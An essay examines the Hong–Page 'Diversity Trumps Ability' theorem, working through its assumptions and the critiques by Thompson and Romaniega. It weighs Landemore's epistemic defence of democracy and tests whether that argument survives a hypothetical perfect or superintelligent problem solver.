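# The Hong–Page Theorem and a Near-Perfect Problem Solver: Does "Diversity Trumps Ability" Survive Superintelligence?

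## The claim that diverse groups outperform the ablest, and its use in defence of democracy

The Diversity Trumps Ability theorem is a mathematical result about groups that solve problems together. For example, a company with a hard problem might test a large pool of applicants, then hire either the ten with the highest scores or ten chosen at random. Lu Hong, of Loyola University in Chicago, and Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, argued in 2004 that the random ten can do better. High scorers tend to attack a problem in the same way, so they get stuck in the same places, and ten of them get little further than one. Random applicants get stuck in different places, so when one stops, another can often carry on.

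As an assistant professor at Caltech, Page built a computer model of problem solvers for fun and found that random groups kept beating groups of the best individuals. He then asked Hong to help him work out when this would happen. Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) explains that the top performers in a large pool inevitably resemble one another, and that a group of them loses more from this similarity than it gains from its extra ability. Their hiring example, quoted by Romaniega (2023), a critic of the theorem, in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, has 1,000 applicants with scores between 60% and 90%, and compares 20 high scorers with 20 people drawn at random. The University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports that random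 groups of 10, 20 and even 40 beat equally large groups of the best on average. The theorem itself covers groups that are large enough, and the size required depends on the pool.

The diversity here is cognitive, meaning that people differ in how they represent a problem and how they search for a solution. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls a way of representing the possible solutions a perspective. The perspective determines which solutions are next to each other. In his example, a cook with a bland squash soup reaches for the cumin on a big spice rack, notices the curry in the next jar and uses that instead. If the rack had been arranged by colour, the cook might have used cinnamon. A heuristic is a method of searching. If two engineers are trying to speed up an assembly line, one might split the tasks into smaller ones while the other changes their order. Each finds an improvement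 the other would have missed, and the company gains a third option, which is to try both at once.

Cognitive diversity differs from what Page calls identity diversity, a mix of races, sexes or ages. The two often go together, because people's lives shape how they see problems, but neither guarantees the other. A demographically mixed team from a single engineering school may search for solutions in much the same way. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) drew this distinction when the result first came out, and added that a person's expected contribution depends on who else is working on the problem. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore draws a sharper distinction, treating gender and ethnicity as possible causes of cognitive diversity and differences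 of opinion as some of its symptoms. She also distinguishes it from differences in values, since people who want different outcomes are no longer working on a common problem.

### Page's four conditions

Page's informal version of the theorem has four conditions:

1. The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution.
2. Every problem solver has enough relevant skill to get stuck in only a limited number of places.
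3. For any solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.
4. The pool is large, and the teams that come out of it have more than a handful of members.

Page concludes that when all four conditions hold, a random team will "almost always" beat a team of the best individuals, in the mathematical sense of "with probability one". He gives the result the same standing as the Pythagorean theorem.

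Page claims that diversity matters more than ability only among people who have already passed some threshold of competence. His second condition is meant to exclude groups below it, such as anthropologists and economists trying to produce cold fusion in a physics laboratory. He also says that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a random team may still win when a condition fails. His list is incomplete, because the proof needs further assumptions, including that all the solvers rank solutions alike and that none of them ever makes a solution worse.

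### Landemore's argument for rule by the many

Landemore uses the theorem to defend epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified partly because it tends to reach good decisions. In Knight, Landemore and colleagues' *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (2016), she traces the idea to a 1986 article by the philosopher Joshua Cohen. The opposing view is that voting only adds up preferences, so the right outcome is whatever the count produces. An epistemic democrat must believe that some answers to political questions are better than others, regardless of how a society chooses among them.

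That belief invites an obvious rival. If there are better and worse answers, some people presumably know more about them than others do, and perhaps those people should rule. Rule by those who know most, or a system that gives their votes more weight, is called epistocracy. Landemore wants to accept that there are better answers and still reject epistocracy. Her argument, which appears in its shortest form in Landemore (2012), *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, comes to this:

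1. Political problems are hard, and nobody can predict which ones a society will face or whose way of thinking they will call for.
2. When a group deliberates about such problems, its cognitive diversity matters more than the individual ability of its members.
3. The cheapest way to get cognitive diversity is to include everyone.
4. So inclusive deliberation is likely to decide better than rule by the few.

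Landemore uses "the few" broadly. In *Democratic Reason*, she claims that democracy is likely to beat alternatives including "a council of experts or a benevolent dictator" (quoted in Ancell 2016, *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)*).

Landemore draws on Hong and Page for the second premise, which she illustrates with three members of the French parliament who must choose a city for a pilot programme. Each city has a true value out of ten. The member from Calvados proposes Marseille, which is worth 7. The member from Corrèze agrees that it should be a big city and suggests Paris, worth 8. The member from Pas-de-Calais objects that Paris is expensive and suggests Grenoble, worth 9. This reminds the member from Calvados of another medium-sized city, Caen, which is worth 10. Three members who all thought like the first would probably have stayed with Marseille.

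Landemore also gives a real example. Residents of Wooster Square in New Haven wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. The police posted a car at the corner in the evenings, but the muggings continued whenever it was away. Someone proposed lighting the bridge. A technician from city hall explained that a high-voltage system under it made electric lights difficult, so someone else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant suggested federal stimulus funds. The city installed three solar lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

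Landemore grants that only a lasting fall in crime would confirm that the group had found the right answer. But the technician and the accountant were there as experts, just as the police were. The case supports bringing together people who know different things, but it does not show that the group must include everybody. A well-chosen committee might also have thought of the lamps.

Landemore answers the case for a well-chosen committee with her first premise, that a country cannot know which problems it will face. If it knew that the next few years would bring only economic trouble, it could fill its assembly with economists of rival schools. But an assembly picked for its range of views on economics may turn out to be uniform on the next question, and nobody can tell beforehand where the useful idea will come from. She finds the same thought in ancient Athens, where the assembly would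 hear only shipbuilders on shipbuilding but let any citizen speak about the public good. For the same reason, she thinks the members of a body too small to hold everyone should be chosen by lottery instead of election. A random sample keeps the variety of the whole population, whereas elections tend to favour the educated and the rich.

The third premise is Landemore's own addition to Hong and Page. She calls it the "Numbers Trumps Ability Theorem", but it has no formal proof, and Romaniega says it is not a theorem. Hong and Page compared two teams of equal size, so their result does not show that a larger group beats a smaller one. To get from diversity to numbers, Landemore needs the empirical claim that more people will usually bring more ways of thinking. She defends this as a plausible assumption because people are born with different aptitudes and live different lives, while the "best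 and brightest" have often been through the same schools. She concedes that the link between numbers and diversity will not always hold, and claims only that it is likelier than the reverse. That seems fair for human populations, but relying on this assumption makes her conclusion much less secure than the mathematics it starts from. She describes the whole argument as *a priori* and built on an idealised picture of deliberation.

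Deliberation is also only half of what she means by democracy. After the talking comes a vote, and for voting she relies on another of Page's results, which says that when a crowd averages its predictions,

collective error = average individual error − diversity of the predictions,

where the errors are squared and the diversity is the variance of the predictions. Page's example is seven forecasters of the 2005 American football draft. Their average error was 137.3 and the variance of their forecasts 102.9, so the crowd's error was 34.4, well below the 75 of the best single forecaster. On Page's reading of this equation, diversity matters as much as ability and no more. The stronger claim, that diversity matters more, depends on deliberation and hence on the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem.

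### A decider abler than any human

Landemore rejects epistocracy for a different reason than David Estlund, the philosopher who gave the problem its modern form. As she reports him, Estlund accepts that some people may know better, but denies that their expertise is beyond the reasonable objections of other citizens, an answer that holds however much the experts know. Landemore argues that epistocracy is not tempting because the most reliable knower is the group as a whole, which on most political questions will do better than any part of it that one could pick out in advance. She would lose this reason for rejecting epistocracy if somebody reliably knew better than the group. At the roundtable she allowed that under some conditions a more autocratic method might give better results, and that people might then have to weigh those results against the fairness of democratic procedure.

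A superintelligence is the obvious candidate for such a knower. The term usually means an artificial agent that far surpasses every human being at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses a stronger definition, an agent more capable than any human *institution* at any task. Under that definition, a superintelligence is more capable than a democratic assembly by stipulation, because the assembly is a human institution. Comparing the two is worthwhile only if "superintelligent" means vastly more capable than each individual human, which leaves open whether a great many humans together could match it.

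Rost describes a superintelligent ruler as the case for epistocracy taken to its logical extreme. He also notes that Landemore assumes the minds in the group are of broadly the same kind, and that nobody has worked out whether her argument extends to a mind that differs in kind from human ones. Her wording supports his point, since she compares the group with subsets of its own members, and a superintelligence would not be one of the citizens.

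Some of the resistance to machine rule has little to do with who decides better. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" The worry is that citizens would stop authorising their rulers and merely defer to them, which would be a loss even if the machine were always right. But Landemore claims that the many are more likely to be right, so her argument has to be tested on accuracy. If one decider is vastly abler than every human, do the theorem's conditions still hold, and does any of her argument survive?

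The condition most obviously at risk is Page's first, that no individual always finds the best solution. But "superintelligence refutes the theorem" could mean any of three things, and they are easy to run together:

- The theorem no longer applies. One of its conditions fails, so the proof guarantees nothing. Because the conditions are only sufficient, random groups might still win for some other reason.
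- The theorem's conclusion becomes false. Random groups in fact do no better than the ablest solver, or than a group of the ablest.
- Diversity becomes worthless. Adding people who think differently to the ablest solver improves nothing.

Suppose that a machine alone solves 97 problems in every 100, a random team of people solves 90, and the two together solve 99. Diversity does not trump ability here, but adding the team solves two more problems in every 100, which could matter a great deal on hard political questions. The example does not support Landemore's claim that the many decide better than a benevolent dictator would, only that the dictator should consult them.

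## The theorem's assumptions and its proof

Page's four conditions are too loose to support a proof. According to *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015), the informal versions written for democratic theorists are inaccurate and have misled some critics. We need the exact version to tell which assumptions a very able solver would break.

Hong and Page start with a finite set X of possible solutions, such as the possible designs for a petrol engine. A value function V scores each solution between 0 and 1 (for an engine, the score is its efficiency), and exactly one solution, x*, scores 1. A solver is a function φ: X → X that takes a starting solution x and returns φ(x), the solution at which it stops searching. If φ(x) = x, a solver that starts at x stays there, so x is one of its stuck points.

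The model represents a solver only by φ. Two engineers who reason differently but always end up at the same designs have the same φ, so the model treats them as one solver. It also ignores how long a search takes.

A solver's ability is the average value of the places where it stops:

E(V; φ) = Σ V(φ(x)) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all starting solutions and ν(x) is the chance that the search starts at x. These chances are the same for every solver, and none of them is zero. A group's performance is the same average, taken over the places where the group stops. A perfect solver would score 1.

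### Ten assumptions

Romaniega spells out ten assumptions behind the proof:

| Assumption | Formally | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Every solver has the same V | All solvers score solutions alike. |
| Unique optimum | V(x) = 1 only for x = x* | There is one best solution. |
| No ties | If V(x) = V(y), then x = y | No two solutions are equally good. |
| Never worse | V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x | No solver swaps a solution for a worse one. |
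| No second wind | φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x | A solver that starts again from where it stopped gets no further. |
| Difficulty | For every φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x* | Every solver fails from at least one start. |
| Diversity | For every x ≠ x* there is a φ with φ(x) ≠ x | Wherever the search stands short of the optimum, some solver can move on. |
| Unique best solver | Only one solver, φ*, has the highest E(V; φ) | Nobody ties for first place. |
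| Relay | A group stops only where φ(x) = x for every member | Each member takes over where the last one stopped, until all are stuck. |
| Unlimited copies | Draws from the pool may repeat the same φ | Whoever picks a group can pick the same solver again and again. |

Hong and Page state or imply all of these assumptions in their 2004 paper except the ban on ties, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson added ten years later in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* Their relay requirement is also looser than the table suggests. They require only that no group gets stuck at a point unless all its members are stuck there, and they offer taking turns as one way to achieve this.

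The assumptions require very little of each individual solver. Page calls his second condition the "calculus condition" and takes it to mean that all the solvers are smart. Formally, it requires only that one could list a solver's stuck points, which is always possible when X is finite. Romaniega notes that a solver who turned every solution into the worst one available would meet this condition. The never-worse condition excludes that solver but admits one who returns every solution unchanged. The diversity condition makes the pool capable, because it guarantees that whenever a solution is not the best, some solver can improve it.

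The difficulty condition, by contrast, guarantees that no solver can take every step alone. (With only two solutions, the two conditions contradict each other.) Hong and Page defend it in one line of *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, saying that it makes the group necessary. They don't argue that real solvers must satisfy it. In 2004, with human beings in mind, that probably seemed too obvious to need an argument.

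### Four solutions and three solvers

Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies the assumptions. It has four solutions, a to d, and three solvers, and every starting point is equally likely.

| Start | Value | φ1 stops at | φ2 stops at | φ3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| **Average value** | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |
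| **Stuck points** | | b, d | a, c, d | b, c, d |

The best solver is φ1, with an average of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. But φ1 gets stuck at b when it starts from a or b. Suppose φ1 and φ2 work as a relay from a. First φ1 moves to b and stops, then φ2 moves from b to c and stops, and then φ1 moves from c to d. The pair also reaches d from b and from c, so its average is 1.

When there are no ties and nobody makes a solution worse, every move in a relay leads to a better solution. There are only finitely many solutions, so the relay must end, and it can end only where every member is stuck. A group's stuck points are therefore the intersection of its members' stuck points. The only stuck point φ1 and φ2 share is d, so their relay always ends there.

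| Group | Shared stuck points | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 and φ2 | d | 1 |
| φ1 and φ3 | b, d | 3/4 |
| φ2 and φ3 | c, d | 13/16 |
| All three | d | 1 |

The solvers φ2 and φ3 are equally able on their own, but φ2 is the better partner for φ1. Adding φ2 raises the average from 3/4 to 1, whereas adding φ3 changes nothing, because φ3 is stuck everywhere that φ1 is stuck. An employer who looked only at individual scores would miss this difference. Hong and Page's central idea, that a solver's value to a group can differ from its individual ability, is sound.

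Romaniega also concludes from the example that a random group without φ1 cannot outperform φ1. This is wrong as stated, because φ2 and φ3 together average 13/16, while φ1 averages only 12/16. From a, φ3 moves to b and φ2 then moves to c, where both are stuck. They also end at c from b or c, so their results from the four starting points are 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, compared with 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1 for φ1.

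His claim holds for a different measure, the set of starts from which a solver reaches the optimum. On that measure φ1 succeeds from c and d, while the other two succeed only from d. Romaniega uses this measure in his simplest version of the theorem, where a group counts as better if it solves some start that the best solver cannot. Hong and Page use average value, as does Romaniega in the version closest to theirs. So by the theorem's own measure, two less able solvers can beat the ablest one without its help. The choice of measure depends on what is at stake, since φ1 is better when only the optimum is useful and the pair is better for avoiding poor answers.

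### What goes wrong when solutions tie

Thompson found that the theorem as printed in 2004 was false. Her counterexample also has four solutions and three solvers, but b and c are equally good. With the values rescaled so that the best is 1, it looks like this:

| Start | Value | φ1 stops at | φ2 stops at | φ3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | d | c | b |
| b | 2/3 | b | c | b |
| c | 2/3 | c | c | b |
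| d | 1 | d | d | d |

This pool satisfies every assumption in the 2004 paper. It meets the diversity condition because φ2 moves from b to c and φ3 moves from c back to b. But a relay that starts at b or c then cycles between them and never reaches d. The best solver, φ1, averages 5/6 alone, and no group can do better. A group can do worse if φ2 or φ3 goes first, because that solver moves from a to b or c, whereas φ1 would have gone straight to d.

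Hong and Page interpreted their diversity condition as guaranteeing that some solver can always find an improvement. Formally, it guarantees only that some solver will move to a different solution. If no two solutions have the same value, every such move is an improvement, because solvers never move to a worse solution. Thompson therefore repaired the theorem by assuming that no two solutions tie.

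Page replied in 2015, in a letter that Romaniega quotes, that the counterexample violates the third condition in his book. He said this condition requires that some solvers can find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book instead requires that any solution short of the best "is not a local optimum" for some of the solvers. Page's argument about the book is stronger, because the 2004 paper first defines a local optimum as a solution from which a solver finds nothing of higher value, and in that sense b is a local optimum for all three of Thompson's solvers. But the paper's formal condition, which the proof relies on, is φ(x) ≠ x, so Thompson was still right about the paper.

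Daniel Kuehn, another defender of the theorem whom Romaniega quotes, dismissed the problem as a "mathematical hiccup". He argued that a shopper who cannot choose between one more apple and one more orange still reaches the till, so a simple tie-breaking rule is enough. Romaniega answers that such a rule can settle the choice between b and c but cannot get anybody to d.

Both of them are right. If the rule ranks c above b, φ3 can no longer move from c to b, because b is now worse. It must stay at c, where φ1 and φ2 are also stuck. The pool then fails the diversity condition, so it is no longer a counterexample. Kuehn's rule makes the theorem true again, but the three solvers still cannot find d.

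One could instead keep the ties and strengthen the diversity condition, so that from every solution short of the best, some solver can reach a strictly better one. Romaniega accepts that this works, but thinks it shows that the theorem is about ability, since it requires a "more able" solver who can improve on the others' work. That stretches the word "able", because in his own four-solution example, φ2 is the only solver who can move on from b, yet its average is lower than φ1's. Hong and Page would reasonably call φ2's contribution diversity.

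A tie between solvers can also break the theorem. Romaniega shows that two solvers can tie for best even when no two solutions tie and all starts are equally likely, contrary to what Hong and Page wrote. For instance, suppose solutions a, b, c and d have values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver stays at a and b but goes from c to d. The other goes to c from a and b, and stays at c. Both stay at d. Each averages 0.625 over the four starts, and together they always reach d. A group of the best solvers would include them both, so no other group could beat it.

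An exact tie like this is a coincidence, and a small change to one of the values would put one solver slightly ahead. The theorem would then hold, but only because its "group of the best" would consist entirely of copies of that solver. The group would exclude a slightly less able partner who would have made it perfect. Real people's scores have a margin of error, so it would be odd to pick a team this way.

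### The statement and the proof

Call the pool of solvers Φ, and let μ be a rule for drawing solvers from it at random, in which each has some chance of coming up. Hong and Page's theorem is then:

*If the assumptions hold, then with probability one there are whole numbers N and N1, with N larger than N1, such that N1 solvers drawn at random perform better together than the N1 individually best solvers from a separate random draw of N.*

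Thompson explains the proof with a six-sided die. Each face represents one solver in the pool, and Solver 1 is the best.

1. **All six solvers together always find x\*.** At any other solution, the diversity condition supplies somebody who can move, and the move must go up. The climb can end only at x*.
2. **A large random group includes all six.** Throw the die 50 times and put the solver for each throw into Group A. The chance that 50 throws miss at least one face is only about 1 in 1,500, so Group A almost certainly contains everybody and scores 1.
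3. **The best solvers from a huge draw are all the same solver.** Throw the die 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers as Group B. Solver 1 will come up about 1,667 times, which is far more than enough to fill all 50 places.
4. **Fifty copies do no better than one.** A second Solver 1 starts where the first one stopped and stays there, and so do the other 48.
5. **Solver 1 is not perfect.** By the difficulty condition, it fails from at least one start. So Group B scores less than 1 and Group A wins.

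The argument uses the difficulty condition only in its last step. If Group A scores 1 and Group B scores the same as its one distinct member, the random group wins by 1 − E(V; φ*), the amount by which the best solver falls short of perfection. Hong and Page's proof uses this same quantity and relies on the difficulty condition to ensure that it is above zero.

Their own version of step 2 does not require the random group to contain everybody. Let m be the chance of drawing the least likely solver. For any solution short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can move on from it, so the chance that a single draw produces somebody stuck there is at most 1 − m. The chance that n draws all produce solvers stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With |X| solutions in all, the chance that the group has any shared stuck point other than x* is therefore at most

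(|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In the four-solution example, with each solver equally likely, ten random draws will produce a group that always reaches d about 96.5% of the time.

For step 3, Hong and Page use the law of large numbers, which implies that in a long enough run of draws, each solver's share of the draws is about equal to its probability. They set N to at least 2N1/μ(φ*), where μ(φ*) is the chance of drawing the best solver. For the die, that comes to 600 throws, so Thompson's 10,000 is more than enough.

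The phrase "with probability one" refers to an endless sequence of random draws. In almost every such sequence, the group of solvers drawn so far eventually becomes good enough, and N1 is a size at which it has done so. This does not guarantee that a random group of a fixed size, such as 20, will win. Romaniega points out that N1 can depend on which solvers happen to be drawn. Hong and Page pick the solvers at random, but they remove most of the effect of chance by letting the group grow until it contains the solvers it needs.

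A large enough random group reaches the optimum from every start, and all its members agree to stop there. Romaniega treats this as a reason to doubt the assumptions, since a real group that sometimes ends in disagreement or error must violate at least one of them. He adds that Landemore herself has written that deliberation "rarely produces unanimity". Although an idealised model can be useful despite some unrealism, as the frictionless plane is in physics, perfect agreement on the optimum is hard to set aside as a detail here because it is how the random group beats the best solver in the proof.

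### Who is in the "group of the best"?

In the proof, the group of the best is one solver repeated many times, and the random group almost certainly includes that solver too. Romaniega concludes that the theorem compares the single best applicant with a set of applicants containing enough people to outdo that applicant, rather than 20 top scorers with 20 random ones. Most people who hear that random groups beat groups of the best will imagine two teams, each made up of different people, and Hong and Page's hiring example encourages this.

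The required group sizes do not fit the hiring example either. Thompson observes that an employer would need to clone the applicants and hire tens of thousands of people. To be sure of getting everyone needed, the employer may have to keep drawing until the whole pool has come up, which takes about 7,500 draws on average with 1,000 equally likely applicants. The assumptions guarantee only one useful partner for the best solver, although a pool with many would need far fewer draws. For a pool of 12, Romaniega estimates about 17 draws to get the best solver and one particular partner, and about 36 to get everyone. Yet Page told an audience at the European Central Bank that "if you do the math", the diverse group almost always wins with groups of 10 or 20. His evidence for groups of that size is a computer simulation, which is separate from the proof.

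Without copies, the best solvers can outperform randomly chosen ones, even in a pool that satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions about problems and solvers. The four-solution example is such a pool. Its three possible pairs of different solvers average 1, 3/4 and 13/16, so a pair picked at random has an expected value of 41/48. The two best solvers are φ1 and either φ2 or φ3, which tie for second place. If a coin toss decides between them, the best pair has an expected value of 42/48.

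Copies also make a wider search for talent produce a worse team. If an employer throws Thompson's die 50 times and keeps the best 50, the team is everybody who came up, and it will almost certainly be perfect. If the employer throws it 10,000 times and keeps the best 50, all of them are Solver 1.

Hong and Page concede part of this, calling the identical group an artifact of using a finite set of solutions. In their general version, they say, the best solvers are similar but not identical. A finite set does make repetition unavoidable in a large enough pool. With four solutions and no ties, only 15 different solvers can satisfy the never-worse and no-second-wind assumptions. The difficulty condition rules out one of them, the perfect solver, so any pool of more than 14 must contain duplicates.

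Romaniega replies that the general version has the same problem. It also allows repeated draws, and it needs an extra assumption that the best solvers are so close to the very best one that they share its failures. If he is right, Hong and Page have assumed rather than derived the claim that top performers think alike. That claim may well be true of people who went to the same schools and passed the same exams, but finding out would require studying people.

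The other assumption that holds the best group back is "no second wind", which means that an agent can't improve on its own answer by trying again. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten human painters would divide up the house. Romaniega borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Jason Brennan. If a magic wand could produce 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a famous unsolved problem about fluids, most people would wave it. Under the theorem's assumptions, the extra 99 would be useless. Real experts can split up the work and get further with more time, and an able group that did so might match any random group.

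### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson writes that the repaired theorem has "no mathematical interest and little content". The theorem assumes that one solver working alone sometimes fails and that the whole pool working together always succeeds, and it concludes that the pool does better. Page had considered the theorem as certain as Pythagoras's. Romaniega agrees that it is certain, but thinks this is only because it is trivial, and compares it to "if *p* and *q*, then *p* and *q*".

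He supports this with a much shorter proof. The difficulty condition guarantees a starting point from which the best solver stops short of the optimum. The diversity condition guarantees that another solver can improve on that stopping point. The two together therefore beat the best solver alone, and the theorem uses probability only to ensure that both are drawn.

The short proof must also specify that the best solver goes first. Suppose the best solver can go from a to d, while the partner can go from a only to c, where both get stuck. If the partner starts, the pair ends at c, which is worse than the d that the best solver would have reached alone. Romaniega writes that adding solvers never makes the result worse, but this is true only if the new solvers go after the existing ones. Hong and Page's longer proof works for any order, because a group whose only shared stuck point is x* will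 reach x* no matter who goes first.

In their conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) concede that on some level the result is as trivial as the critics say, but they consider the charge unfair because every theorem is contained in its premises. They compare it with the Condorcet jury theorem. In a majority vote between two options, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. That also follows from its premises, and it still surprises people. They believe Hong and Page's result is surprising in the same way, because most of us expect the people who are best at a task to form the best team for it.

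Romaniega rejects the comparison. Deriving the jury theorem's conclusion from its premises takes mathematics, and the result is something nobody could have guessed. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. Hong and Page's conclusion needs no calculation once their assumptions are stated in full. Their proof does contain a rate, the bound on shared stuck points given above, but that rate describes how quickly random draws collect the needed solvers. Romaniega says the probabilistic part of the proof would work just as well for coloured stones in a box.

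Landemore and Sakai are right that a theorem can be both tautological and surprising, but Hong and Page did not prove the surprising claim. It would be surprising if a mediocre team regularly beat a team of different, brilliant people. Hong and Page proved that a team containing the best solver and some useful partners beats the best solver alone, which is much less surprising.

Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, "Ability Trumps Diversity", to show how much the result depends on the assumptions. He keeps most of Hong and Page's framework but allows disagreement. If one solver proposes a change and the next one reverses it, the discussion ends. In his ability group, nobody ever makes a solution worse. The members of his diversity group think in many different ways, but one of them makes one solution worse. The ability group always reaches the optimum, while the diversity group sometimes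 stops at a disagreement before reaching it.

This result weakens the case for diversity less than its name suggests. For every solution short of the best, Romaniega's ability group still has somebody who can move on from it, so the group keeps the part of Hong and Page's diversity condition that their theorem needs. His theorem does show how heavily theirs depends on the never-worse condition, since one bad move by one member is enough to reverse the ranking. Romaniega claims no social significance for his result.

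The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson is more generous to Hong and Page. He considers a coach picking a relay team, who will obviously take the fastest runners. Many people conclude from such cases that one should always build a team from the best individuals. Mayo-Wilson thinks Hong and Page showed that this is not a conceptual truth, because it fails in a coherent model of group work. He grants that their model has peculiar features, but thinks one coherent model is enough to refute a claim about what must be so.

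In Hong and Page's relay, a solver's usefulness depends on its teammates, unlike a fast runner's in a race. A solver helps only by getting past the places where the others are stuck, and individual scores do not measure that. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* similarly argues that diversity "doesn't really trump ability" but can help people pass the baton to one another. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and passing the baton is useful only when one does.

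## A solver that always finds the best answer

Suppose a machine, S, joins the three solvers in the four-solution example and goes straight to d from every starting point. S averages 1, while the best of the original three averages 3/4. S is a perfect solver, the extreme case of a superintelligent decider, and is simpler to analyse than a machine that sometimes fails.

S breaks only one of the ten assumptions:

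| Assumption | With S in the pool |
|---|---|
| Shared values | Holds. S scores solutions as everyone else does. |
| Unique optimum | Holds. The problem is the same as before. |
| No ties | Holds, for the same reason. |
| Never worse | Holds. S always ends at the highest value there is. |
| No second wind | Holds. If S starts again from d, it stays at d. |
| Difficulty | Fails. S misses d from no starting point. |
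| Diversity | Holds. S can move on from a, b and c. |
| Unique best solver | Holds. Only S averages 1. |
| Relay | Holds. S can take turns like any other solver. |
| Unlimited copies | Holds, though a second S adds nothing to the first. |

S meets the diversity condition on its own, even if every other solver in the pool returns every solution unchanged. Romaniega objects that the condition is really about ability, a criticism that does not fit φ2 but fits S well.

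No other solver can do as well as S, either. Every starting point has some chance of coming up, so a solver averages 1 only if it reaches d from all of them, and any two solvers that do so are the same function.

### From an unproved conclusion to a false one

With S in the pool, the proof holds until its last step, which requires the best solver's shortfall from perfection, 1 − E(V; φ*), to be greater than zero. For S, this shortfall is exactly zero, so both groups score 1.

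A conclusion may still be true when its proof fails. Page allows for this by calling his conditions sufficient but not necessary, and *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* defends the theorem's relevance to democracy in roughly the same way. It accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases, but argues that people can still pass the baton in them.

The conclusion cannot be rescued in this way when the solver is perfect, because it is then false. No solution is worth more than 1, and S always reaches a solution worth 1, so no group can do better than S.

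This proof uses almost nothing from the model. It works for a group of any size and variety, whether its members take turns or divide up the work. Hong and Page say their model leaves out communication and learning, but adding them would not help the group. Capping values at 1 is only a choice of scale, so the result does not depend on it. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false if the pool contains even one perfect solver, so Page's remark is wrong about his own first condition.

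The theorem's group of the best comes from a random draw of N solvers. A small draw might miss S, and a random group that included S could then win. But according to the theorem, suitable group sizes exist with probability one, and there is some chance (one in four, if the four solvers are equally likely) that S is the first solver drawn. In that case, the group of the best always includes S, whatever sizes we choose, and no group can beat it.

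A perfect solver also makes diversity useless in one sense, because adding other solvers to S cannot improve its answers. Diversity still helps solvers that have to work without S, just as φ2 still helps φ1.

### When people do as well as a perfect solver

A defender of Landemore could reply that S is not a citizen and does not belong in the pool. Without S, the theorem applies again, regardless of what machines exist outside the pool. But it then compares people only with each other, so we have to look at the scores to see how they compare with S.

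In the example, φ1 and φ2 together tie with S. Between them they always reach d, so they average 1, and S cannot improve on that. The same is true of any human pool that meets the diversity condition without help, as long as the other assumptions hold. The first step of the theorem's proof shows that such a pool always finds the best answer, even though each member is fallible.

Anyone who thinks the theorem's assumptions describe a country's citizens must also think that no machine, however intelligent, could decide better than those citizens do together. This implication is easy to miss because people usually remember the theorem as a claim that the many do somewhat better than the few. It would be a strong defence of democracy if the assumptions were a believable description of citizens.

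Without φ2, the two remaining people, φ1 and φ3, both get stuck at b, so they average 3/4 and S beats them by 1/4. S also has the higher average whenever everyone in the human pool shares a stuck point short of the optimum. A search that starts there stays there, while S goes on to x*, and every starting point has some chance of coming up. So, if the other assumptions hold, S ties with the whole human pool when that pool meets the diversity condition and beats it otherwise.

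The condition almost certainly fails for people. It applies to every solution short of the best, so a single blind spot shared by everyone violates it. Even if a fourteenth-century town council facing the plague had admitted every inhabitant, nobody would have suggested antibiotics.

LiCalzi and Surucu reach a similar result for teams searching a large set of solutions. Two agents can sometimes solve a problem that neither could solve alone, but if the agents are not creative enough, a team of any size may fail. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, argues that Landemore's use of the theorem underestimates how complex political problems are. He attributes this to an "oracle assumption", roughly that people can tell which of two proposals is better once they have seen both. His own model of deliberation drops this assumption and still finds a benefit from diversity.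 But he concludes that diversity alone is not enough to show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative. Democratic deliberation certainly could not outperform a perfect solver, which would be one such alternative.

If there were a tie, the choice would depend on something other than the quality of the answers, such as speed or cost. S would be faster. Starting from a, it reaches d in one move, while the human pair needs three. Either side could be cheaper. Hong and Page point out that people who see a problem very differently may have trouble understanding one another's solutions, so a diverse group may spend much of its time explaining. S avoids that, but it might cost far more to build and run than an assembly.

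There are also reasons for democracy that have nothing to do with accuracy. Estlund and Landemore (2018) discuss several in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*. One is that voting is fair, although they note that tossing a coin is also fair in the thin sense of giving nobody more power than anyone else. Another is that citizens are equals, so none of them should have a lesser say. Estlund and Landemore think people who argue this way need to explain why an equal vote should matter more than avoiding injustice if some other procedure would make fewer unjust decisions.

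If the citizens and S tie, this objection does not apply, because the citizens would avoid every bad decision that S would avoid. Even a small preference for equal status would then be enough to justify choosing democracy. If S is strictly better, the objection applies again, and the democrat has to say how much worse a decision can be before equality no longer justifies it.

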